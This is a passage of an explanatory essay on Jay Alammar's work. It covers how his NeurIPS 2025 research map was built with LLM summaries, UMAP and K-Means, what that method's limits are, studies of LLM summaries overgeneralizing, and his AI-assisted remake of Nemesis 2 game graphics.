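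Raschka's outline of his article has no entry for the message format, which is half of what DigitalOcean recommends in Alammar's post. Raschka is the better guide for a reader who wants to know why the network is designed the way it is. But he writes that leading developers all use much the same architecture, and he suspects that most progress comes from data and training methods. If so, the format deserves the space Alammar gives it, because it is the part of the model that application developers work with, and a mistake in it can make the answers worse without causing an error message.

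"The Illustrated GPT-2" didn't need to cover this, because GPT-2 is a base model with no roles, channels or tools. In that post Alammar compared it to the next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard. Raschka still recommends learning GPT-2 first because it is simple enough to show the fundamentals. A reader who knows it will recognize most of gpt-oss's structure and will mainly have to learn about the mixture of experts. The largest GPT-2 uses all 1.5 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas gpt-oss-120b has more than 70 times as many parameters but uses only a little over three times as many per token.

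## Models as tools: a map of NeurIPS 2025 and redrawn game graphics

Alammar's posts on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss explain how models work. In "Inside NeurIPS 2025: The Year's AI Research, Mapped" (2025), he uses models to help people keep up with research. He used language models to summarize 5,787 of the conference's papers and build a map that places papers on similar subjects near each other.

The conference had 1,676 attendees in 2012 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025, according to a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025). At five minutes each, reading only the abstracts of the 5,787 papers Alammar mapped would take about 480 hours, or 12 working weeks. He thinks models should help people absorb more information. In his 2021 workshop paper, he described the same problem and asked researchers to publish their work in more forms. One person with access to the papers and some models can make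 the map without the researchers' help.

### From papers to a map

The method has six steps.

1. An LLM answers one prompt about each paper. It gives a summary, the problem, the method and an explanation for a five-year-old.
2. An embedding model turns each abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
3. A program called UMAP reduces each list to two numbers, which give the paper's position on the map.
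4. An algorithm called K-Means divides the papers into clusters.
5. Clustering the centres of those clusters produces larger groups, so that broad topics contain narrower ones.
6. An LLM names the clusters in two passes. The second pass keeps neighbouring clusters from having the same name.

UMAP first finds each text's nearest neighbours among the full embeddings. It then arranges the points on a flat surface so that near neighbours stay close together as far as possible. The two directions on the map have no meaning of their own, unlike north and east on an ordinary map. The distance between two groups that are far apart doesn't reliably show how different they are, because UMAP is designed mainly to preserve close relationships.

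K-Means requires a preset number of clusters. It places one centre, called a centroid, for each cluster and assigns every point to the nearest centroid. Then it moves each centroid to the average position of its points and reassigns the points, repeating both steps until nothing changes. For example, if the numbers are 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the two centroids start at 1 and 2, only 1 belongs to the first centroid in the first round. The second centroid moves to 7, the average of 2, 9 and 10. Now 2 is closer to the first centroid and switches. The centroids move to 1.5 and 9.5 and stay there, leaving 1 and 2 in one cluster and 9 and 10 in the other.

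In mathematical terms, each round reduces this sum until it can't reduce it further:

Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here μⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, and the inner sum covers the points x in that cluster. The algorithm makes the clusters compact, but it doesn't check whether they match subjects a researcher would recognize. Changing the number of clusters changes the division, and changing the starting positions sometimes does too.

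Suppose one cluster holds papers on generating video and the cluster next to it holds papers on answering questions about video. A model given one cluster at a time might call both "Video models", which is accurate but doesn't help a reader of the map tell them apart. A second pass can give them distinct names.

### What two dimensions lose

Alammar made an earlier version of the map around 2022 from 10,000 popular posts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Cohere's documentation reproduces the tutorial in a chapter called *Topic Modeling*, and Plushcap's catalogue entry for the original blog post, *Combing For Insight in 10,000 Hacker News Posts With Text Clustering*, lists him as the author. The two maps use many of the same tools but differ in important ways.

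| | Hacker News map | NeurIPS map |
|---|---|---|
| Text behind each point | Title of a post | Abstract of a paper |
| Reduction to two dimensions | UMAP | UMAP |
| What K-Means clusters | Full embeddings of 1,024 numbers | Positions on the map |
| Larger groups | Clustering of the centroids | Clustering of the centroids |
| Labels | Keywords | Names written by an LLM |

In the tutorial, Alammar warned readers that they might be surprised to see one cluster in two places on the map. The cluster was split because K-Means had grouped the posts by their full embeddings, which he said contain much more information about a post than two dimensions can hold. For the NeurIPS map, he clustered after reducing the embeddings' dimensions, so the clusters reflect only the information that the reduction kept.

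Reducing the number of dimensions unavoidably distorts some distances. Four points can all be the same distance from one another in three dimensions, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but not on a flat sheet of paper. UMAP has to flatten thousands of points from far more dimensions, so it places some papers closer together than their abstracts justify and separates others that belong together. K-Means then groups the papers using these distorted distances.

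In exchange, every cluster is a single region that needs only one label, because K-Means on a flat map draws a straight border halfway between neighbouring centroids. That is a reasonable trade for a map that people will browse, but it is less suitable for measuring how large a field is, since UMAP's placement alone may put a paper near a border on the wrong side.

The change in labels is a clearer improvement. For Hacker News, Alammar used a method from Grootendorst's program BERTopic that picks words common in one cluster and rare in the others. One cluster of questions was labeled "life, reading, hn, blogs, books", and the reader had to work out what connected the words. An LLM-written name saves the reader that work, but it can make a loose collection of papers look like an established field.

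The tutorial also shows how sensitive embeddings are to wording. Before mapping 3,000 posts that began with "Ask HN", the site's label for questions to other users, Alammar removed those words so that the embeddings would reflect the rest of the title. He then clustered the centroids, and the first division separated posts about hiring and job hunting from everything else. Abstracts also have stock phrases, so papers could end up closer together because their authors write alike.

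### Counting the papers

Alammar found that about 28% of the papers were on multimodal models, which combine text with images, sound or video. Reinforcement learning and reasoning each made up about 13%, with 766 papers on reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had been released that January.

Alammar's total of 5,787 papers is 497 higher than the official count. NeurIPS reports that it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.5%, but those figures cover only the main track. The poster sessions also include position papers, which argue for a point of view, and papers on datasets and benchmarks, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Most of the extra papers are probably from the datasets and benchmarks track, whose standards the organizers have brought close to those of the main track. In 2024 it accepted 25.3% of submissions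 and the main track 25.8%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). Including these papers makes sense on a map of the year's research, although it should somewhat raise the share of topics that need many new tests.

The ranking of the fields is harder to confirm. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed all the accepted papers from 2024 and 2025 in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* and called reinforcement learning and robotics the dominant and fastest-growing field. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, counts keywords instead. It lists 174 papers under "Reinforcement Learning", about 3% of the accepted papers it tracks, whereas Alammar's 13% would be about 750.

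These results can all be correct, because each analysis uses different categories. Praas and colleagues group reinforcement learning with robotics, but many robots have to interpret camera images and spoken instructions, so a paper about one could also count as multimodal. In a set of 100 papers divided as Alammar's were, 28 would be on multimodality and 13 on reinforcement learning. If 8 of the 28 were about robots, moving them to a joint category with reinforcement learning would leave 20 papers on multimodality and put 21 in the joint category, reversing the ranking.

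Paper Copilot also counts the keywords "Large Language Models" (201 papers) and "LLM" (137) separately, so a subject can look smaller than it is when only some researchers abbreviate its name. The count for reinforcement learning leaves out papers that use it without listing it as a keyword.

The paper by Yue and colleagues on whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities, a runner-up for the NeurIPS best paper award, is hard to sort. It covers reinforcement learning, reasoning and LLMs, and some of its experiments use images, but K-Means has to put it in one cluster. The Hacker News tutorial mentions soft clustering, which lets a text belong partly to several topics. (The tutorial compares this to a common method it calls "Linear Discriminant Analysis (LDA)", but the topic method with those initials is latent Dirichlet allocation, a different method.) The paper could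 then count as 50% reinforcement learning, 40% reasoning and 10% multimodality, which would make the totals fairer but the map harder to label.

The number of clusters also affects the percentages. With only a few large groups, "multimodality" can include image generation, video and medical scans, each of which might fall below 5% if the papers were split into many small groups. In the tutorial, Alammar advised starting with five to eight clusters and adding more as one gets to know the material. He also acknowledged that there are many clustering methods, each with many settings. HDBSCAN, for example, sets the number of clusters automatically but sometimes leaves a large share of the texts unclustered.

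The 28% figure means that a lot of the research at NeurIPS 2025 combined different kinds of data, but it doesn't establish that multimodality was more than twice as important as reinforcement learning. The map covers one year, so it can't show a trend. The comparison by Praas and colleagues is more useful for that. They also report that China has overtaken every other region as the largest contributor and that Europe specializes in explainable AI, which a map based on the content of abstracts can't show.

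### Whose models, and whether to trust them

Alammar used models from Cohere, his employer, and the post is in part a demonstration of what Cohere sells. The Hacker News tutorial had a similar purpose, and Cohere now uses it to teach customers about its embedding service. In a blog post about joining the company, Alammar said he enjoyed working with models hosted by someone else because he no longer had to load them and manage the memory himself. This is a real convenience for someone with thousands of papers to process, and Cohere uses it as a selling point.

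His interest doesn't invalidate the method. Other companies sell models that summarize and embed text, and UMAP and K-Means are free, so anyone could repeat the exercise with different models to see whether the same topics appear. But his interest is a reason not to take the post as evidence that Cohere's models are the best choice. A comparison of several companies' models on the same few hundred papers would be better evidence.

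The summaries are the riskiest part. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, such as "the treatment is effective" instead of "the treatment was effective in this study". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem.

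Much of the study's material was medical, and none of the ten models came from Cohere, so its error rates may not apply to Alammar's map. The models are also old by now. Current ones may do better, but the study's newer models tended to overgeneralize more than its older ones.

Machine learning papers are open to the same mistake. Yue and colleagues drew their conclusion from particular training methods and models much smaller than R1. A careless summary would reduce it to "reinforcement learning does not teach models to reason". Later studies that did find newly solved problems would then seem to contradict it more than they do. An explanation for a five-year-old is especially likely to drop such limits, because the model is prompted to keep it simple. Alammar's own teaching has the same difficulty, but he redraws his pictures repeatedly before publishing them, and nobody can revise 5,787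 summaries that carefully.

A bad summary does less damage on the map than it would in a report. Each paper's position comes from its abstract, so an error in the summary doesn't move the paper, and a reader who finds an interesting area can open the papers themselves. The summaries only have to be good enough to help someone decide what to read. They become dangerous when people read them instead of the papers, because a summary that leaves out an important condition is usually as fluent as one that keeps it.

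### Dr. Venom, redrawn

Alammar had used models as tools for a more personal purpose in "Remaking Old Computer Graphics With AI Image Generation". The post appeared on his blog after his 2022 explanation of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Max Glenister linked to the post on his own site in 2023.

Alammar set out to retell the opening sequence of *Nemesis 2*, a 1987 video game for the MSX home computer, in much more detailed pictures. The game's villain, Dr. Venom, appears in a dramatic reveal, and Alammar called the project a reproduction of "one of my childhood nightmares". Over a few days he worked with the image generators Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney, and compared where each succeeded and failed.

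The work began with prompting, in which the user describes a picture and the model generates it. Stable Diffusion can also alter an existing picture according to a text, which suits this project because the original panels already show what each scene should contain. Inpainting came next. The model replaces only the part of a picture that the user marks, so a bad window on a spaceship can be fixed without changing the rest of the ship. Outpainting extends a picture beyond its edges, for instance when a face fills the frame but the scene needs the room around it. Finally, Alammar combined pieces by hand, as an artist would in image-editing software.

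The later stages were necessary because prompting alone didn't give him the scenes he wanted. He wrote that he had "wrestled" with the tools. A text prompt leaves most of a picture undecided, and the model fills in the rest differently each time. This is no problem for a single illustration, but in a sequence a villain has to look like the same person in every panel. The new pictures also have to match the old ones closely enough for someone who remembers the game to recognize them.

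The post shows the original panels in one column and the new ones in another, so readers can see at a glance whether a generated picture has lost something from the original. The summaries of NeurIPS papers are harder to check because readers would have to read the papers. Alammar left the new Dr. Venom out of the comparison because he wanted people to meet the character in the video, with the music.

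Image generators have improved a great deal since then, but consistency is still a problem in professional work. In *Research & Development*, the artist mackenziko (2026) used newer tools, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 2, to develop ideas for a crime and horror game. In June 2026 the artist called such tools "incredibly powerful" for prototypes but advised teams to be careful about using them for finished work, citing image consistency, quality and possible copyright infringement. This is one person's judgement, but mackenziko was doing much the same kind of work as Alammar.

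The newsletter may never have included the image experiment. None of the three early letters listed in the Reletter directory mentions images in its title or description. The directory gives a total of five issues, and the other two could have linked to the post. The newsletter's main posts from 2025 are about language models and research papers, not image experiments.
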